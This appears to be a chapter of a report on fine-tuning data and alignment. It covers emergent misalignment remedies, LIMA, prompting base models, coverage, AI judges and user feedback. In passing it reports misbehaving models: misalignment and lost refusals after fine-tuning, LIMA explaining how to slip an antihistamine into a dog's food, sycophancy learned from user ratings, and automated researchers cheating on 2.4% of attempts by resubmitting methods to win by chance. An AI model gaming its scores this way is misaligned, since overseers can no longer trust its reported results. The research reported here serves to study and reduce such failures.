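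The best remedy for flawed data is to find and correct the flaws, because the alternatives leave some of the damage in place. Early stopping takes little effort when intermediate versions of the model are available, but it does not suit safety-related advice, and it would have done little to preserve the refusals lost after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. LoRA preserved those refusals well at first, but much less after 5,000 examples. Mixing in good data reduces misalignment in general use but can hide any that remains.

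Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as normal behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which this reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions with a similar form could bring the misalignment back, even if their meaning was the opposite. This effect was weaker, but still present, when the model had written its own training responses or when the responses included reasoning.

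### Repeating safety tests after tuning

Developers still need to retest the finished model whichever of these remedies they use, and the choice of questions matters more than their number. If a model gives no misaligned answer in 800 attempts, 100 for each of eight questions, the true rate on those questions is probably below 0.4%. But the test doesn't measure how often the model gives misaligned answers to other prompts, such as a question about a fishing trip or a request for Python.

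Developers can derive better tests from the training data. They can repeat standard safety questions in the format, language and vocabulary of the domain examples, and add images if the training used them. To check for correct behaviour in the wrong context, they can sample training questions and write a counterpart to each in which the same answer would cause harm. Bakman and colleagues used a language model to do roughly this, so it need not take long, though a model may miss some dangerous counterparts.

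The tests should cover several qualities, because one can decline without the others. Of the 15 cases in which Schreiber and Goldstein found damage, only five showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. A developer also needs to run the same tests on the model before tuning, since two of the models in the privacy and safety experiments already gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the physical-safety questions at that stage.

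## How much data is needed, and how much must come from people

There are two reasons to doubt that fine-tuning requires large collections of human data. If 25 good answers can undo the damage from training on animal breeding, a small set of examples may also be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. And models can write prompts, responses and judgements themselves.

### One thousand examples

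Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for small datasets in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with responses, without preference judgements or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, took 50 from an academic dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people.

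Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These percentages include ties, which makes LIMA look stronger, and people preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of comparisons. Still, LIMA tended to beat a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 model-written examples in Alpaca.

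In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on more varied prompts and on better responses each improved the model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT, but training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not.

The figure of 1,000 leaves out much of the human work behind the data. The researchers accepted a Stack Exchange answer only if its score was at least 10, so the 400 answers from that site represent at least 4,000 reader votes. They also filtered the answers for style, picked the Reddit stories by hand and used 50 more prompts to choose which saved version of the model to keep. Zhou and colleagues admit that the effort of constructing such examples is hard to scale up.

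LIMA was weakest where it had few or no examples. Its training set contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Adding 30 training conversations reduced its failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Only 13 training examples concerned harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious test prompts. One user wanted to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, and LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

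### Prompting without training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) presents URIAL, a method that puts a list of rules and three sample questions with answers in front of every request and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. OpenAI had tried similar prefixes on GPT-3.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades out of 10:

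| Base model | Prompted with URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Prompting nearly matched fine-tuning for Llama 2 but did much worse for the newer models. The gap was widest on the second turn, where the prompted GPT-4 base model scored 5.04 and the released GPT-4 scored 9.03. Replacing the single-turn samples with two-turn ones raised the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, so the lack of two-turn examples explains part of the weakness here too. Adding more samples helped only up to about 10 to 30 samples.

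Some of URIAL's success also came from its sampling settings, which make the model always pick the most probable token. With these settings and no examples in the prompt, a base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.5 on first turns, compared with 7.0 with the full prompt.

The developers' versions were trained on far more data. In a fairer test, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues used the same examples, numbering from three to 4,000, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn of a conversation, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second.

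### Where small sets fall short

People mostly judged LIMA on open-ended requests, where good organisation counts for a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of each task. On school mathematics, the model trained on LIMA's examples got 14.7% right and the one trained on task examples got 46.5%. On multi-step reasoning questions, the figures were 21% and 36%.

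With up to 10,000 examples, accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Multiplying the data by a fixed factor therefore multiplies accuracy by another fixed factor. If b were 5, doubling the data would raise accuracy by 15% of its current value, and ten times as much data would raise it by 58%. The law must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

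Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more data. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore seems about right for style but too strong for skill. Two of the three researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and benefits from this conclusion, but the accuracy figures do not depend on anyone's opinion of the answers.

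Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a measure that can accommodate both sides. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has access to a model's parameters θ and must reach a score of at least δ on a task T:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of added parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers tried many programs and reported the shortest that worked. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 72.2% on school mathematics. It scored 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes, and much larger programs brought no substantial improvement. SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving up to a program size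 of about 6.2 gigabytes.

A few hundred bytes can therefore bring out most of a strong model's ability, while the last gains can take vastly more. But the measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. The researchers had a large dataset of solved problems to choose from and tested many settings, so a short program does not imply that a developer needs to collect only a little data.

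### The coverage principle

Whether a few examples are enough depends largely on how often the base model already writes good responses. Under a KL penalty, as explained earlier, training multiplies the starting probability of each response, so a response that starts out extremely rare usually stays rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage for a model π̂ and a source of good responses π as

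Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

where y is a response drawn from π. This is the share of good responses that the model writes at least N times too rarely, so a lower value means better coverage. The researchers prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to succeed with a number of samples on the order of N. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

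When the reward is pass or fail, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all K attempts fail. If the model answers correctly with probability p, at least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | At least one correct in 16 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 693 |
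| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | about 693,000 |

This explains LIMA's results fairly well. Pretraining text contains many helpful how-to answers, so a thousand examples only have to make such answers more common. Correct multi-step solutions and tactful refusals of disguised requests are presumably rarer. Demonstrations can make these responses likely enough for the model to produce them during reinforcement learning. Training on easier prompts can also raise the chance of success on harder ones, so a low starting probability makes learning difficult but not impossible.

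A model can have low loss and still have poor coverage. In one experiment in *The Coverage Principle*, a model's predictions kept improving on average while its coverage got worse. Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect, because it keeps raising the probability of demonstrations the model already reproduces easily, which makes other useful responses less likely.

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, tried to prevent this by skipping the examples whose loss had fallen most since the start of training. On Olmo 3 7B, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by up to 3.1 points in mathematics and 16.8 in programming. After the same reinforcement learning, the share solved on the first attempt was also up to 3.9 points higher for models trained this way. There was no gain on one mathematics test. A demonstration is therefore most useful when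 it contains something the model rarely writes, and a large dataset can add little if it repeats what the model already does well.

### Judgements by models

With AI feedback, a language model compares responses in place of human annotators. People first write principles, such as a rule against helping with violence. The model is then given a prompt, two responses and one or more of these principles, and picks the response that fits better. Its choices are used to train a reward model or serve directly as preference pairs for DPO. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI and used it for judgements about harm, while people still compared responses for helpfulness. The Claude model in the LIMA comparison was trained with this kind of feedback.

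The LIMA researchers also measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people, using the same instructions for both:

| Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two crowd workers | 82% |
| A crowd worker and a researcher | 81% |
| Two researchers | 78% |
| GPT-4 and a crowd worker | 78% |
| GPT-4 and a researcher | 79% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is on a par with human annotators, but their comparison used only 50 pairs of responses, so each figure could be off by about 11 points. GPT-4's repeated verdicts also almost always matched, a difference from human annotators that the table does not show. By the earlier calculation for independent errors, a majority of three people would be right about 96% of the time, while three verdicts from GPT-4 would be right about 87% of the time, hardly better than one.

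Using several models as judges would help only if their errors differed. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, collected responses from more than 50 models and found the responses unusually similar. The models' judgements may be similar too, although the researchers did not test this.

Agreement also depends on the task. Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare answers from their two versions of Llama, using the general instructions from the LIMA study. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. On school mathematics, it preferred the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the task version in 0.24%, although the task version was right about three times as often. GPT-4o apparently preferred the chatty style of the LIMA answers.

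A model trained on such judgements learns their errors. If GPT-4o's verdicts on mathematics became preference data, training would favour friendly wrong answers over terse correct ones. The judge's preferences come from its training data, which includes earlier human judgements biased towards length and agreement. Written principles correct a bias only if someone has noticed it and described it precisely enough for the judge to apply them. Giving the judge a reference answer, or criteria written for the prompt, reduces the problem, but someone has to supply them.

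People and models can also share the work. Suppose that a developer wants to know how often people prefer one kind of response, has a model judge a very large set of pairs, and has people judge a random sample of the same pairs. The sample reveals the model's bias, and the developer can subtract it. How much human work this saves depends on how closely the two agree. If each kind of response wins about half the time, an agreement rate of a gives a correlation of ρ = 2a − 1 between the two sets of judgements, and the number of human judgements needed for a given precision falls by a share of ρ²:

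| Agreement between model and person | Human judgements saved |
|---|---|
| 78% | 31% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 81% |

At the level of agreement in the LIMA study, the developer would still need more than two thirds of the human judgements. This calculation is for estimating an average, and training a reward model on mixed labels could save more or less. Skipping the human sample removes the need for any human judgements but leaves the model's bias in the result.

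### Responses and prompts by models

Feuer and Hegde kept the human prompts from WildChat and had other models write the responses. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 of these conversations, with responses by Qwen2.5 72B, plus about 120,000 examples aimed at general knowledge and algebra. The resulting model beat one trained on the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 mixture on average over nine tests, with only 40% as many training examples. The study includes no version with purely human-written responses, so it does not show that model-written responses are better than human ones.

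It does show how much the choice of writer matters. The prompts and the number of conversations are the same in every row here.

| Model that wrote the responses | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0% | 37% | 29% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1% | 26% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 34% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 38% | 30% |
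| Command R+ 104B | 13.4% | 28% | 31% |

The responses affected chat scores greatly, instruction-following somewhat and scientific knowledge hardly at all. No single model, including the largest, generated the best responses for every test, so a developer has to try several. Mixing responses from different models didn't help, although earlier research had found that varying the prompts does.

Models can write the prompts as well. The few direct comparisons with human-curated data have given conflicting results. LIMA's 1,000 curated examples tended to beat Alpaca's 52,000 synthetic ones. In *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024), synthetic examples in several languages beat a multilingual version of LIMA's data, even after the researchers cut the synthetic set to the same size. That test used a 7-billion-parameter model for European languages, which may have needed more help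 with the task than LIMA's 65-billion-parameter model, which worked mainly in English.

The quality of generated data is easier to improve than its coverage. A better model writes better responses, but a model asked to invent prompts lacks information about what a company's customers will want next month. Alpaca's prompts were far shorter and tamer than those real users sent to WildChat. Generated prompts are most useful for filling a gap that someone has already found, such as a lack of conversations in which users reveal details gradually.

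### Checks instead of judges

When a program can check a response, a verifiable reward replaces the annotator's judgement and is often more accurate. In the mathematics comparison, GPT-4o ranked the two Llama models in the wrong order, whereas checking their final answers would have ranked them correctly. No annotator needs to read the thousands of attempts the model makes during training, which is why developers can do so much reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

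People still supply the problems, and someone must provide the answers or tests used to check the model's work. Models can generate more problems, but a wrong answer key trains the model towards wrong answers. Selecting good problems also takes a lot of work, as it did for the Guru dataset. A model that never passes the check needs demonstrations first, though a strong base model can start without them, as Olmo 3 RL-Zero did.

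A check also misses any quality it doesn't measure. A program can pass its tests and still be impossible to maintain, and no test can show whether a condolence letter is kind. To judge these qualities, developers instead use a model, with or without a rubric, or people.

### Corrections from users

People who use a chatbot often tell it what was wrong with a reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, and GPT-4o labelled 26.5% of them as renewed attempts with feedback, such as a request for more detail. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. Nobody has to pay for this feedback, and it comes from people who wanted the answer.

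The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the reply that a user had criticised, taking the criticism into account. They then used the original and the rewrite as a preference pair for DPO, along with a summary of the user's tastes from earlier conversations. A judging model compared the trained model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
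| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% |

About 70% of the improvement came from rewriting alone. The users' feedback added nearly six points on this test, but only about one point or less on two standard tests of chat quality. In a separate study, ten people preferred the model trained with feedback to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases.

Users' feedback is noisy, and some of it is harmful or contradicts what the user said before. Training improved the score by 23.4 points when a reward model filtered the pairs, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. The method avoids paying people to judge new conversations, but it still needs a reward model trained on earlier preferences. Data from 1,268 users also gave better results than the same amount from 10 users.

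The experiment probably understates what such feedback could achieve. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues replaced the replies in WildChat with new ones from Llama, so the users' complaints referred to text that was no longer there. However, they did not compare the method with paid annotation of the same conversations. They also report that feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but they simulated the users in that part. The simulated users' remarks about mistakes came from an earlier dataset in which people had marked each solution step as right or wrong.

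Training on user feedback also risks making a model sycophantic, as OpenAI found with its thumbs-up ratings, because when a user rejects a correct answer, the resulting preference pair favours the wrong one.

### What developers reported in 2026

An experiment at Anthropic went further and let a model choose the training data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The automated researchers read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor and used the score to guide their next attempt. They were not allowed to use test questions or responses from a stronger model.

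The best method for each behaviour also worked on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. Of 1,601 methods, 74% trained the small model on its own output, such as answers where it had resisted a user's false belief. This fits the coverage principle, because the model could already produce good responses. Larger training sets did not lead to higher scores.

For seven of the behaviours, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the best automated method beat the best human idea each time. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated result is the best of about 150 attempts.

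In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The paper compares those 2,400 examples with about 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

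That comparison overstates the reduction in data. The early version had already received some supervised training on alignment data, and Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat used their data to build whole assistants. Claude Sonnet 5 also selected its examples by their effect on the same audit that produced the 65%. People had chosen the ten behaviours and how to measure them, and the researchers say that the approach cannot work on a failure that has no test. About 2.4% of the automated attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

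In documents from 2026, other developers differ in how much they rely on people. DeepSeek keeps human annotation to a minimum, while OpenAI has physicians review health-related responses on a large scale. Neither company says how more or less human data would have changed its model.

The substitutes replace different parts of the work:

| Source of data | Best substitute | What people still supply |
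|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Model-written prompts that fill known gaps | Real requests, and decisions about which gaps matter |
| Preference judgements | Automatic checks where they exist, and otherwise a judging model with written principles or a rubric | Answer keys and tests, the principles, and a sample of judgements to detect the judge's biases |
| Domain data | Practice on checkable tasks, and rubrics that a model drafts from an expert's answer | Reference answers, warnings about serious mistakes, local rules and expert review |
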